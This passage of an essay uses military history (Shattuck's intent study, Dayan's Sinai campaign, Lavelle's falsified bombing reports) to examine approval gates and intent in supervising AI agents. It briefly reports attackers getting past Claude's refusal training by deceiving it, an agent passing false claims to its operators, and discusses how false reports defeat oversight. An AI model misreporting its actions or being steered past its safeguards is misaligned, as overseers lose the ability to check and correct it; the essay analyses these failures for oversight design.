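As a remedy, Shattuck proposed that units invent three to five situation reports for each exercise and film the commander and the subordinates separately as they reasoned aloud about them. Everyone would then watch the films together and look for differences in the reasoning, even where the answers agreed. This would have exposed the three coincidental matches, which cannot be detected from the answers alone.

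A gate could include a small version of this. Before approving the switch-over, the retailer's head of operations might ask the agent what it would do if every check passed but a tenth of customers could not log in. If it answered by talking about keeping to the forty-minute schedule, she would have good reason to withhold approval. She would still have to think of the right question, and she might never think to ask about twins.

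### What the successful officers did

Company commanders whose responses matched the intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the battalion order and its intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

The others generally did not mention the intent statement. Some made tactical errors, such as moving a company when there was no time and the enemy would have hit it from the side. A few refused to act without more information, and some had information about the enemy but did not use it. Others stuck to their assigned mission when something unexpected nearby threatened the whole operation. Officers also disagreed about vocabulary, even though their profession has written definitions. This is worrying because if two officers mean different things by "delay", one of them can follow an order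 perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months. Length of service made no visible difference to how well they matched the commander's intent. With only sixteen officers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the common assumption that people learn each other's wishes just by working together for a long time.

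Referring to the intent statement looks like the easiest habit to teach, and a principal could instruct an AI agent to do it at every major decision. But the study doesn't show that the habit caused the success. Better officers may have been more likely both to reread the order and to succeed. An agent can also quote the intent to justify a decision it would have made anyway.

### The case for loose control anyway

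Defenders of mission command can reply that detailed control would do worse. No commander has the knowledge or time to make every important decision in a battle. A company that has only a list of tasks has nothing to guide it once the tasks become impossible. Shattuck's results give this argument some support, since the officers who clung to their assigned missions failed by treating a mission order as a detailed one.

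Finney and Klug (2016), in *Mission Command in the 21st Century*, argue that centralised control could not keep up with events in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Local leaders needed freedom to act, but they also needed to know the wider aim, because something that worked in one neighbourhood could undermine the effort across a city.

The Army's favourite examples include the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their landing zones. Small groups of them attacked whatever enemy positions they found, and some German reports put the American force at ten times its real size. An approval gate would have been useless because the approver could not have found the groups that needed approval.

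Armies tend to remember the successes, though. Subordinates with a clear goal and wide discretion can also get in each other's way, as they did under Moshe Dayan's orders in Sinai in 1956. Shattuck's study cannot settle the argument because it had no comparison group of companies that faced the same surprises with more detailed orders.

The defence is convincing for battles, but less so for work that can safely stop, because whoever is doing that work can ask instead of following a bad plan or improvising. The agent in the retailer's trial run could have listed the doubtful records and waited.

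### Whether armies practise it

Finney and Klug, who edited their book for an Army readership, saw several signs that the force did not fully understand or practise mission command, even though it was written doctrine. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The Army revised its doctrine in 2019 partly because it had been using "mission command" as the name for a philosophy, a function and a system all at once.

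The problem is worst on home bases. A review in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, looked at 52 student research projects and identified excessive bureaucracy on Army bases as one obstacle to command by intent. Officers who spend years under detailed rules in peacetime get little practice in using their judgement, and their commanders get little practice in letting them.

Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) tried to measure doctrine and practice separately in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*. They scored American doctrines, technologies and operations from 1989 to 1993 as −1, 0 or +1. They interpret the 1993 revision of the operations manual as an attempt to correct course after the experience of those years, and they hold that new technology can help or hinder mission command. Better communications, for example, let a subordinate learn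 more about the wider situation but also let a distant general interfere.

An officer's superiors tend to tighten control in quiet times, because they answer for every mistake and have time to supervise. People who use AI agents seem more inclined to loosen control, because supervision takes up the time that the agent was supposed to save. A company that announces it will manage its agents by intent may therefore end up with few approval gates and without a useful statement of intent.

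### Trust in an agent that is good at odd things

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should put AI agents under human commanders who give them a mission and an intent. Nichols, who learned mission command in the military, has tried this at home with dozens of agents that look for underpriced computer hardware, and reports failing at first to convey intent to them, then learning how. *Humanity’s Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) goes further, arguing that AI could make war too fast for human thought and make commander's intent decisive. If so, there would be no time for approval gates and control would depend on the intent statement alone, and Shattuck's results are not encouraging about how well that would work.

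Trust is the first condition that is harder to meet with agents. Commanders judge subordinates partly by extrapolating from what they have seen them do. A commander who has watched a captain plan a difficult counterattack can safely assume that the captain can read a map. Nichols uses test results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to show why this fails with agents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a thirty-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

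Nichols proposes qualifying agents task by task, as armies do with people and equipment. This is sensible for planned work, although an agent that succeeds in six out of six attempts could still have a true success rate of about 60 percent. It helps less in the unexpected situations that commander's intent is meant for, because people can't certify an agent for a task they didn't expect.

A commentary in *Parameters*, the Army War College's journal, argues for a standard that shifts attention from a model's reliability to its "cognitive fit" with the humans it works with, according to the journal's *From the Editor in Chief* (2026). Shattuck measured something close to fit, because a competent officer could still choose an action that the battalion commander did not want.

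### Shared training, and a cheaper way to test

Soldiers learn what their commanders want partly through exercises. A War on the Rocks article on mission command and AI describes how decision games, map exercises and rehearsals build unspoken knowledge that helps people decide quickly and is always tied to its context. An AI agent has learned from an enormous amount of text, but it has usually never rehearsed with the person it works for.

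Long service under the same commander didn't visibly help Shattuck's officers, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. But the officers had all been trained by the same Army, and some still disagreed about basic terms. The retailer and its agent could go a whole project without noticing that they disagree about what "duplicate" means.

One large advantage of agents is that they can be tested much faster than people. Shattuck needed more than two weeks to get eight episodes from each battalion. A principal could test an agent in hundreds of invented situations in an afternoon, before the work begins, and compare its choices with their own. The results would apply only to the version tested, and only if it behaved the same way on the real job.

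The principal would also need to form an opinion before seeing the agent's. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that commanders who work with AI come to defer to it instead of using their own judgement, and that judgement needs practice to develop at all. Shattuck's procedure contains a partial safeguard, because the battalion commanders had to state the response they expected before they saw the real one. They still accepted three substantially different responses, which we know only because their expectations were on record.

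### Accountability with only one side left

In an army, subordinates answer to the commander for how they use delegated authority, and the commander answers for everything. Nichols points out that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable when ordered into a position, so the commander has to take responsibility for all of the risk. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point warns that autonomy without accountability erodes trust.

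A captain out of radio contact expects questions later and acts with that in mind. An agent has no career to lose, which has the benefit that it won't hold back for fear of blame, but its principal has to find other ways to restrain it. Limits on what the agent can access, logs it cannot alter and a working stop control can provide some of the restraint.

The Army now uses AI to help write its doctrine. According to *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), the responsible office hopes to improve its processes and deliver its publications faster. The Army admits that the technology has flaws, and DefenseScoop quotes the advice to treat it like a "resourceful and motivated young officer" whose knowledge may have gaps. Unlike a young officer, however, the software cannot be held accountable for a mistake in a manual, so the writer who used it must be.

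A human subordinate can also refuse an order. American doctrine requires soldiers to obey the law of war, so an officer who understands that an order has a criminal purpose has grounds to reject it. The nearest equivalent in an AI agent is the model's training to refuse harmful work. GTG-1002's operators got around that training by deceiving Claude, so they could not tell it their real intent. This probably put them at some disadvantage, since an agent that believes it is testing a client's defences may fill the gaps in its instructions as an honest tester would. Attackers whose model has no such training can state their purpose openly and get the full benefit of commander's intent.

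## The Israeli advance into Sinai, 1956

Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai Peninsula on 29 October 1956 and captured nearly all of it in about a week. General Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, gave his commanders very few approvals, and two commanders went beyond what he had allowed. General Assaf Simhoni, the head of Southern Command, sent tanks into battle a day early, and they won an important victory. Ariel Sharon, who led the paratroop brigade, got permission to send a patrol into the Mitla Pass but sent a force large enough to fight a battle, and 38 Israeli soldiers died there.

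### A target, an axis and a time limit

Dayan once said he could point to the Suez Canal on a map and tell an Israeli unit, "There's your target and this is your axis of advance." The unit would have 48 hours to get there. It would have to keep signalling its progress, but it could not ask for more men, weapons or vehicles during the fighting, because he had none left to give.

This is sparse gating with a single gate at the start. Headquarters learns from the commander's reports how far the unit has advanced, but not what it is about to attack. The order also contains no statement of intent.

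Speed was one reason Dayan worked this way. The historian Eric Hammel writes that Dayan expected the United States and the Soviet Union to demand a ceasefire almost at once, so he wanted to reach every goal as quickly as possible. Shamir (2025), in *Theater Commander*, also stresses the importance Dayan gave to speed. Military analysts later called the Israeli system "optional control", according to *The rise and decline of ‘optional control’ in the IDF*, a study of how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave and then withdrew this freedom.

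The Spectator (1957) reported that Dayan did not excuse a unit for failing in its mission unless it had lost half its men. Officers therefore had an incentive to keep going, since they could expect trouble if they stopped too early but could hope that a victory would excuse them if they went too far.

### Why the tanks were supposed to wait

Bregman explains in *Israel's Wars 1947-1993* that the war began with a secret agreement, under which Israel would attack towards the canal to give Britain and France a pretext to intervene. Britain and France would then tell Egypt and Israel to withdraw from the canal, and seize it if Egypt refused. Four days before the attack, Dayan wrote in his diary that the whole plan assumed British and French forces were about to act.

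But Israel had to go first and fight alone for at least a day. If its allies changed their minds, it would be left at war with Egypt alone, and the world would see it as the aggressor. Dayan therefore kept the opening attack small. He dropped a battalion of paratroopers near the Mitla Pass (395 men according to Hammel, 385 according to Bregman) and sent an infantry brigade to take a road junction just across the border. Two larger forces were to move into position and wait for the government's orders, which would depend on what Britain, France and Egypt did.

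If the allies failed to appear, Israel could still bring the paratroopers home and call the operation a raid, but tanks in the middle of Sinai would have been much harder to explain. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had at first wanted a campaign with limited troops, according to JTA's *Unknown Facts of Sinai Drive Revealed by Dayan on Third Anniversary*, a news report on the first extracts from Dayan's diary.

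The date for using armour was thus a political approval gate. Whether it was safe to approve its use depended on decisions in London and Paris that a general in the desert could not observe.

### The 7th Armoured Brigade goes in early

Dayan's *Diary of the Sinai Campaign* says that Simhoni had specific orders not to use armour before 31 October and had heard the reason for them, but disagreed with it. He did not want to rely on somebody else joining the war, and he thought waiting would waste the surprise Israel had achieved.

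Michelson, in a Hebrew-language study of how the IDF learned from the Sinai war, confirms that the 7th Armoured Brigade entered the campaign a day ahead of the General Staff's plan and against Dayan's instructions. He adds that historians have argued a good deal about the decision.

Hammel puts more weight on an unexpected opportunity. On the afternoon of 30 October, Simhoni learned that Israeli jeeps had driven through the Deika Pass without meeting any Egyptians. The pass led to the rear of Abu Agheila, the main Egyptian position in the area. Simhoni sent in the brigade without consulting Dayan, who was travelling around the front.

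The accounts also disagree about when Dayan found out. His diary describes a sharp argument with Simhoni on 30 October. In Hammel's version, Dayan learned of the move just before five the next morning and nearly cancelled it, but the leading tanks were already close to the Egyptians. If the diary is right, Dayan had time to stop the brigade from attacking but chose not to, and so approved the breach afterwards, whereas if Hammel is right, he found out too late to stop it safely. The diary is probably the better source for the date because it fits Michelson's timetable, although Dayan prepared it for publication after the war and had a reputation to protect.

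Dayan wrote in his diary that he also let the move stand because he sympathised with it. He would rather restrain a spirited horse than prod a reluctant mule.

The attack went very well at first. A battalion-sized force took the main camps at Abu Agheila in an hour, and other parts of the brigade pushed west to within ten miles of the canal. Meanwhile, Britain and France did enter the war, so the risk the gate was meant to control never materialised.

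The advance also did harm that is easy to overlook because it fell on other units. The 7th Brigade had split into three groups that were running short of ammunition and working vehicles, and the Egyptian position at Umm Katef blocked their supply road. Hammel says this forced Simhoni to order a risky frontal assault there. The first brigade's attack failed, and its commander lost his job. The second brigade's commander died leading another failed attack, after which the Egyptians slipped away at night. Israel might have had to take Umm Katef anyway, but probably with less haste.

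### A patrol at the Mitla Pass

Sharon's main force crossed Sinai by land and joined the paratroopers east of the Mitla Pass. According to the fullest account, from the popular military history site Weapons and Warfare, Sharon radioed for permission to take the pass, and the General Staff told him to stay where he was. Early the next morning, 31 October, it sent a second message telling him not to advance.

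At eleven o'clock Colonel Rehavam Ze'evi, Southern Command's chief of staff, arrived in a light aircraft, and Sharon asked again. Ze'evi allowed him to send a patrol, provided it did not get entangled in fighting. It is unclear whose authority Ze'evi was using. According to Michelson, Sharon's brigade answered directly to the General Staff, which had already refused.

Sharon assembled what he called a patrol under Major Mordechai Gur, with six half-tracks (armoured troop carriers) at its head. The encyclopedia article *Operation Kadesh* lists two infantry companies, a mortar battery and some light tanks. In The Jerusalem Post's *Paratroopers*, Uri Dan, a journalist who went in with them, put the number at about 200 men.

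The Egyptians had made the pass look abandoned and opened fire once the Israelis were inside. Gur's men were trapped for hours. Sharon sent more troops, who cleared the Egyptians from the slopes that evening.

*Operation Kadesh* reports 38 Israelis and 260 Egyptians killed, and Dan counted about 120 Israeli wounded. Wikipedia's *Mitla Pass* lists 40 Israeli "casualties" besides the wounded, presumably meaning 40 dead. Israel lost 172 soldiers in the entire campaign, so even by the lower figure, more than a fifth of them died because of this one patrol. Some of these dead belonged to the rescue force, which no one had ever asked Ze'evi to approve.

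### Sharon's reasons and Dayan's complaint

Sharon argued that his brigade was badly exposed far behind Egyptian lines, on open ground with little protection against tanks, and that the pass would be easier to defend. His worry was reasonable, since Egypt's only tank brigade was on the move that day, although it was on another road and Israeli aircraft stopped it.

Weapons and Warfare also says neither Sharon nor his officers knew the parachute drop was a pretext for the British and French. The drop had served its purpose as soon as the paratroopers landed, so the brigade didn't need to conquer anything. But an officer dropped beside a pass without knowing this will naturally think he is supposed to take it. Secrecy had prevented Dayan from explaining his intent to the people who most needed to know it.

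Sharon's ignorance of the secret agreement is a better excuse for wanting to advance than for what he did. He could understand the two refusals and the condition attached to the patrol without knowing about the agreement.

Dayan considered the battle unnecessary. He pointed out in his diary that the paratroopers returned to their old position after taking the pass, which makes it hard to argue that they needed it for their defence. But he objected more to their calling the operation a patrol to satisfy the General Staff. He would have preferred them to defy him openly, and he regretted that he had not built enough trust for them to do so.

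That complaint shows the main difference between the two breaches. Simhoni broke a clear order, and anyone who learned where his tanks were could see that he had. Sharon had approval from Ze'evi, who had made a real decision at his gate, but about a different operation from the one that took place.

A better explanation might have stopped Sharon, who did not know the purpose of the restriction. If the diary is accurate, it would not have stopped Simhoni, who already knew the purpose and thought it was wrong.

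### Judging a breach by its result

Much of the difference between Simhoni's and Sharon's results came from things neither of them controlled, so the results are weak evidence that Simhoni showed initiative and Sharon was reckless.

If Britain and France had backed out on 30 October, Simhoni's tanks would have committed Israel to a full war without allies, and the capture of Abu Agheila would have made it harder to present the invasion as a raid. If the Egyptians had in fact abandoned the Mitla Pass, Sharon would have captured it without losing anyone, and people might now cite his patrol as an example of good judgement. Neither change would have made the original decision wiser or more foolish.

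Simhoni's gamble was arguably worse than Sharon's. Sharon risked several hundred soldiers, while Simhoni risked Israel's diplomatic position on his own guess about what two foreign governments would do. But Simhoni had found an undefended route that might have closed within a day, and a general who never uses such opportunities will lose battles. A fair judgement has to be based on what each man knew and was allowed to decide at the time.

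The army's treatment of them can't settle the question. Simhoni died in a plane crash as the war ended. Sharon's career stalled for about five years, according to *Ugda Szaron w wojnie szesciodniowej* (Przybylo, 2021), a Polish study of his division in the 1967 war. The 7th Brigade's success had a larger effect. Shamir writes that the campaign revealed the power of Israel's armoured corps and set off a revolution in its strategy. That may well have been the right lesson about tanks, but it doesn't show whether a general should ignore a political deadline.

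Success also affected the records that the army used to study the war. Michelson found that units that had done well tended to submit longer reports than units that had failed. The 7th Brigade submitted 112 pages, including appendices, while the 10th Brigade, which had failed at Umm Katef, submitted four pages. Anyone studying the campaign would therefore have had far more to read about what went right.

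The researchers could not properly examine the reason for the gate. In December 1956 the head of military intelligence, Yehoshafat Harkabi, ordered the teams from the army's staff college to leave out the foreign role in the war and the political considerations behind the plan. The college admitted in its summary that it had drawn few lessons about the General Staff because security rules kept the team from seeing what it needed to understand the decisions. Without the facts that made the early use of armour dangerous, it would look like a disagreement about tactics.

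### What a tighter approval would have changed

Ze'evi permitted a patrol on the condition that it not get entangled in fighting. He apparently set no limit on numbers or weapons. He also doesn't seem to have said what Gur should do if the Egyptians opened fire after he was inside, when that condition would no longer be useful.

A narrower approval might have allowed thirty men in three vehicles, without tanks or mortars, to go as far as a named bend in the road and turn back at the first shot. It could have required Sharon to ask again before sending anyone after them. Fewer men would then have been in the pass when the shooting started. A limit on size would also have made a breach obvious, whereas Sharon could stretch the word "patrol" to cover two companies.

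It might not have prevented the battle. The Egyptians could have trapped thirty men as easily as two hundred, and Sharon would surely have wanted to rescue them. Requiring permission for a rescue would also have been uncomfortable, since men could die while headquarters decided. The safest gate would have been a third refusal, perhaps with a flight over the pass to look for Egyptians, though an aircraft could have missed well-hidden troops.

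Simhoni's order already contained a date, so more precise wording would not have stopped him. Dayan lacked a way to enforce it. He could have kept the 7th Brigade under the General Staff's direct command, so that Simhoni had no right to move it. But Sharon's brigade was already under direct command, and that made little difference once the brigade was a hundred miles away with a determined leader. Dayan would also have had to stay where his officers could reach him, which he disliked doing.

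### Dayan's verdict on his own method

Dayan was unusually frank about what had gone wrong. He wrote that with so much reliance on improvisation and no strong controlling hand, "our capacity for misadventure" was limitless. His brigade commanders had enormous independence and failed to coordinate. Once, a whole brigade stood and watched while two others fought for an objective. Time's *100 Hours*, a review of Dayan's diary, mentions an engagement in which Israeli forces knocked out eight of their own tanks in five minutes. Golda Meir, a former foreign minister, objected that such details would only hurt the parents of the dead.

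The Israeli writer Uri Avnery was harsher about the campaign as a whole. He considered it militarily faulty, even though the victory made Dayan famous as a general. Dayan may also have set a poor example, since he seldom respected the chain of command himself, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Shamir's biography.

But he did not conclude that the army should approve more of its officers' decisions. Michelson reports that he worried the long study of the war would cost the army its initiative and talent for improvisation. The Israeli system of optional control continued to develop until the 1970s.

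## General Lavelle's air strikes on North Vietnam, 1971–1972

General John Lavelle took command of the US Seventh Air Force in Saigon in the summer of 1971. Between November 1971 and March 1972, his aircraft made a series of planned raids on North Vietnam, although the rules allowed them to attack only in response to a threat. His command reported raids as responses to enemy fire whether or not the enemy had fired. The Air Force removed him after a sergeant wrote to a senator about the false reports. Lavelle and his defenders have argued that his superiors, up to President Richard Nixon, wanted the raids.

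The people who set Lavelle's limits were in Washington and relied on what his command told them, whereas Dayan could tour the front in Sinai and find out where his tanks were.

### A permission that depended on the enemy

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968 but kept sending unarmed aircraft to photograph it, with fighters as escorts. The House Armed Services Committee's *Unauthorized Bombing of Military Targets in North Vietnam* (1972) records a hearing with Lavelle and General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff. Ryan read out the June 1970 rule for what was officially called "protective reaction". Fighters could attack any missile or anti-aircraft site south of the 20th parallel that "fired at or was activated against" American aircraft. They had to respond immediately and could not come back later to retaliate.

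Washington had therefore approved these strikes in advance, on a condition that only the aircrews could observe. The unit that had dropped the bombs then reported to Washington whether the enemy had fired.

Other targets needed specific permission. Lavelle asked General Creighton Abrams, who commanded US forces in Vietnam. Abrams sent the request to the Pacific commander, who passed it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird. Washington gave such permission for five days in December 1971 and two in February 1972. Otherwise, Lavelle said, the usual answer was to make a plan and be prepared.

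By late 1971 the condition had become hard to apply. Missile crews used to track aircraft with their own radar, which set off a warning in the cockpit. North Vietnam then linked its long-range radars to the missile sites, so crews could leave their own radar off until the last moment. Lavelle concluded that the whole system was "activated against" his aircraft whenever they flew over the North.

Lavelle was probably right about the danger, but his reading removed the condition from the rule, because if the defences were always activated, any flight was allowed to attack at any time. When a congressman asked whether protective reaction required pilots to find that they were under fire, Lavelle said he was sure that had been the intent.

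### How many raids were in dispute

The Air Force counted 28 unauthorised missions between 8 November and 8 March, with 147 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Seventh Air Force flew about 25,000 sorties in that time, so the disputed ones were roughly 0.6 percent. *Violating Reality* (Clodfelter, 2016) puts the total at between 25,000 and 40,000, which could lower the share to 0.4 percent. Lavelle thought there had been fewer than 20 of the disputed missions. *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026), which argues Lavelle's side of the case, reports that Nixon had approved two of the 28, both attacks on artillery.

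The targets included airfields, radars, missile sites and missiles on transporters. Ryan objected that commanders had told the pilots before take-off to hit a particular target whether or not anybody fired at them.

The Air Force proved far fewer reports false. Ryan told the committee in the morning that there were three, and in the afternoon that there were four. Three flights on 25 February had bombed trucks, and one on 4 March had bombed a missile transporter and fuel drums, but the reports listed anti-aircraft sites. Investigators had not checked the rest of the 28 in the same way, because Ryan considered the first three sufficient. Those three were enough to remove Lavelle, but the extent of the falsification is unknown.

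It is also much easier to prove that a report names the wrong target than to prove that the enemy did not fire, since a pilot may not notice a shell that misses. The Defense Department's chief lawyer, J. Fred Buzhardt, concluded that the department could prove the absence of enemy fire with any confidence for only one mission, a raid on Dong Hoi airfield on 23 January.

### How a true report became a false one

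Lavelle ordered the Dong Hoi raid because he expected a North Vietnamese MiG fighter to use the airfield to attack American B-52 bombers. He said that Abrams approved the raid. The lead pilot radioed that the mission had succeeded with no enemy reaction. Lavelle, who was in the control room, said they could not report "no reaction". He told the House Armed Services Committee that their authority was for protective reaction, "so we had to report there was some enemy action".

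He later said he had meant them to report hostile radar. His director of operations, Major General Alton Slay, instead told the wing commander, Colonel Charles Gabriel, to report that the enemy had fired. The standard form listed four kinds of reaction: missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and MiGs. It had no entry for radar, so intelligence analysts chose anti-aircraft guns.

A hurried remark about one raid had become standard procedure, and Gabriel recalled Slay telling him to report a reaction every time, "regardless of whether or not there is a reaction".

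The wing also sent Seventh Air Force secret messages about what it had really hit, so the command had both a false and a true account of the same raids. The sources disagree about who else received the true account. Ryan testified that it went to nobody outside Seventh Air Force. Clodfelter writes that from February, Lavelle sent Abrams accurate summaries of 70 percent of the disputed strikes, and that these went on to Laird and Nixon without anyone complaining about them.

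Lavelle's testimony in June 1972 fits Ryan's version better. He had never seen one of the secret messages, and when a congressman asked whether the information about the trucks had gone to anybody except a computer, he said no, and that it would have been almost impossible to extract from the computer's totals. But he also said that everything he personally reported to Abrams was accurate. The summaries may have listed the targets without mentioning whether the enemy had fired first. In that case, Washington could have known what the bombs hit without knowing that the raid broke the rule.

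### A raid reported honestly

On 5 January, less than three weeks before Dong Hoi, Lavelle's aircraft bombed a radar station at Moc Chau that had helped MiGs shoot down three American fighters. The rule did not permit strikes on such radars, but Lavelle's command reported the target truthfully. The Joint Chiefs asked what authority he had for the strike. Lavelle argued that he was allowed to hit radars that guided missiles and guns, and that this one guided MiGs firing missiles. By his account, they replied that they sympathised but he had no authority, and told him, "Don't do it again."

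A rule change on 26 January allowed aircraft to fire radar-seeking missiles at stations like Moc Chau in most of the North when MiGs were in the air and showed hostile intent.

The system worked in this case, because a true report led the Joint Chiefs to refuse openly and then to reconsider the rule. But Lavelle's command also learned that an honest report could bring a reprimand, and the false report about Dong Hoi came before the rule changed. No direct evidence shows that the reprimand led to the false report, but the command did have a reason to avoid another reprimand.

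### A sergeant's letter

Two days after the Dong Hoi raid, Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at Udorn air base in Thailand, asked a crew the routine debriefing question of whether they had received enemy fire. They answered, "No, we didn't, but we have to report that we did," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (2007). Franks objected, and two superiors told him he was under orders.

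Franks, 23, wrote to Harold Hughes, a senator from his home state of Iowa and a critic of the war. Hughes read from the letter on the radio later that year, in a recording replayed by WUTC (2012). Franks wrote that he and his colleagues had been "falsifying classified reports". Hughes gave the letter to Senator Stuart Symington, who sent it to the Secretary of the Air Force. It reached Ryan on 8 March, 43 days after the debriefing, with the signature and date removed. Ryan sent the Air Force's inspector general to Vietnam the next day.

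Lavelle stopped the raids when the inspector general showed him the false reports. He told three of his staff to find a way to continue the raids while reporting them accurately, but they could not. This is strong evidence that the false reports were more than a clerical problem, because the raids could not continue without them.

Many other people had been involved. In March 1973 a Senate committee considered whether to promote 180 Air Force and Navy officers connected with the disputed strikes. Some of them may have known nothing about the reports, but the crews and Franks's superiors did, and Ryan still learned of them only through Congress. A complaint through the normal chain of command would have gone to the officers who were passing on the order.

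The Air Force then announced that Lavelle had retired "for personal and health reasons". In May, after Congressman Otis Pike asked for an inquiry, it admitted that Ryan had relieved him. At the June hearing, Pike asked whether any American pilots had been lost or saved because of the raids, but no one asked how many people the bombs had killed.

### What his superiors said in private

The case against Lavelle is that he ordered raids outside his written limits and his command hid this from Washington. In October 1972 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 against letting him retire as a lieutenant general, so he retired with two stars instead of the four he had held in Saigon.

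Lavelle's defenders reply that people with the authority to change the limits had encouraged him to stretch them. Lavelle said that in late 1971 Laird privately told him to interpret the rules liberally and not to ask Washington for a ruling, and promised to back him up. At a conference in Honolulu in December, Lieutenant General John Vogt, who later succeeded Lavelle, brought a similar message from Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Vogt told commanders to use protective reaction more aggressively and said the Chiefs would not question their aiming points. He also recommended increasing the escort from two aircraft to sixteen, which looks more like a bombing force than an escort for a reconnaissance plane.

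The White House tapes, which Air & Space Forces Magazine brought to wider notice in 2007, support this reading. The State Department's official transcript, *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, covers a discussion of missile sites on 3 February 1972 between Nixon, his adviser Henry Kissinger and Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador in Saigon. Nixon said that protective reaction should now include "preventive reaction", that Abrams should call all such strikes protective reaction, and that the military should stop describing its operations in briefings. He told Bunker, "Do it, but don't say it." He also asked, "Who the hell's going to say that they didn't fire?"

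The president was thus ordering a misleading description much like the one Lavelle's command was already using. In June he told Kissinger that he felt bad about pushing Lavelle into this and then "giving him a bad rap". Three days later he told reporters that the bombing had not been authorised.

Lavelle also respected some limits rather than simply ignoring his orders. When reconnaissance aircraft photographed about 60 tanks just north of the border with South Vietnam, his men wanted to destroy them before they crossed. He refused because he could find no reading of the rules that would allow it.

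But the tapes do not show that Nixon authorized all the raids. He spoke to Bunker after Dong Hoi and the earlier strikes, and he extended the rule only to missile sites, whereas Lavelle's targets also included airfields. There is no direct evidence that Bunker passed the message on. Moss and Nichter (2010), in *It's a bad rap for him*, place the decisive moment a day before the Bunker conversation, when Nixon told Laird and Moorer to stop requiring permission for each missile site. However, the words they quote concern what would happen once the North had launched its big offensive, which began on 30 March.

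Nixon also told Bunker that attacks on the North had to stop from 17 February to 1 March, while he was visiting China. During the visit, he wanted only protective reaction "in the technical sense". The three flights that bombed trucks and reported anti-aircraft sites took place in the middle of this period.

### Why the Senate refused to restore his rank

In 2009 an Air Force board that corrects military records cited the tapes and recommended restoring Lavelle's rank. President Obama endorsed the recommendation in 2010, but Carl Levin and John McCain, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, turned it down that December.

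Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Lavelle* (2023) reports the senators' reasons. They thought the tapes were insufficient proof and pointed to seven strikes that Lavelle had authorised during the China trip. Laird had contradicted himself. He said in a 2007 letter that he had authorised planned strikes, but according to a 2008 biography he had disagreed with Abrams's request for that authority. The senators also thought the Air Force had given too little weight to the false reports.

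William Webster, a former director of the FBI, then led a review and concluded in 2015 that Nixon and Lavelle's superiors had approved the strikes implicitly and orally. He did not hold Lavelle legally culpable for the false reports but found him partly responsible, because Lavelle had told his staff not to report "no reaction" and had not made clear what he meant. Congress later raised Lavelle to lieutenant general in the defence act for 2025. Clodfelter wants all four stars restored and objects that Webster's team never saw important documents that stayed classified until late 2015.

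Webster's division of the blame seems broadly right. There is good evidence that Lavelle's superiors had encouraged him to bomb, but much weaker evidence that any of them approved the false reports before February. Lavelle told Congress that Abrams could not have known about them.

### How nobody had to decide

The written rule gave Washington two chances to decide. A commander who wanted to hit a forbidden target had to ask first, and someone had to approve or refuse. If he struck without asking, an honest report would show afterwards what he had done, and the Joint Chiefs could object, as they did over Moc Chau.

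As Lavelle remembered it, Laird advised him not to ask, which removed the first check. The false reports removed the second. Everyone could then treat the decision as somebody else's. Lavelle was interpreting a rule, Laird had only urged him to use the authority he had, and Abrams knew about some of the raids but not the false reports. The Joint Chiefs could keep a strict rule in force while hoping for results it did not allow.

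When the raids became public, only the written rule counted, and Lavelle had no document showing that anyone had relaxed it. An approval that the approver can later deny gives the subordinate little protection. It also gives the approver poor control. Nixon wanted a pause around his China trip, but he could not tell from the official reports whether it was holding, because "protective reaction" now covered both genuine self-defence and planned raids.

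### What more approvals would have caught

Requiring Washington's approval for every planned strike would have exposed the conflict early, because the Joint Chiefs would have had to permit or forbid the bombing of an airfield whose guns might not fire. This would have been practical for some of the raids, because Lavelle had photographs of the missiles and trucks before he sent aircraft against them. It would have been harder at Dong Hoi, where the weather was getting worse and the MiG might have arrived before Washington answered. Written approval would also have protected Lavelle. He would probably have obeyed a written refusal, since he obeyed the rules about the tanks.

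More approvals would not have helped with the false reports of anti-aircraft fire if the approvers had relied on the same forms. The GTG-1002 hackers also received false claims from their agent, but they could check a claimed password by trying it. Even when subordinates report honestly, the truth may not reach the people at the top, as the launch reviews before the Challenger accident showed.

Evidence outside the control of Lavelle's command exposed the false reports. The inspector general compared the standard forms with the secret messages about what the aircraft had really hit, and they did not match. An inspector from outside Seventh Air Force who made this comparison for a few random missions each month might well have found the problem before Franks's letter arrived.

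Debriefing alone worked less well. Franks learned the truth by asking the crew, but he belonged to the same wing, and his superiors could order him to write a false report. Debriefing served as a check only because he could tell a senator what he had learned. It also depended on which senator he chose, since one who supported the war might have thrown the letter away.

Even a good inspector would have struggled to establish whether the enemy had fired, because pilots could miss the fire and the guns left no record the Americans could examine. A limit based on a target's location or type would have been easier to enforce, since photographs could show both.

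## The launch reviews before the Challenger accident, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned past a rubber seal in one of its two booster rockets. The night before the launch, the company that made the boosters had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather, then changed its mind. The officials who gave the final approval heard nothing about this. As far as we know, no one at NASA intended to deceive them by not passing on the doubts about the seal, whereas General Lavelle's command had hidden the truth with false reports.

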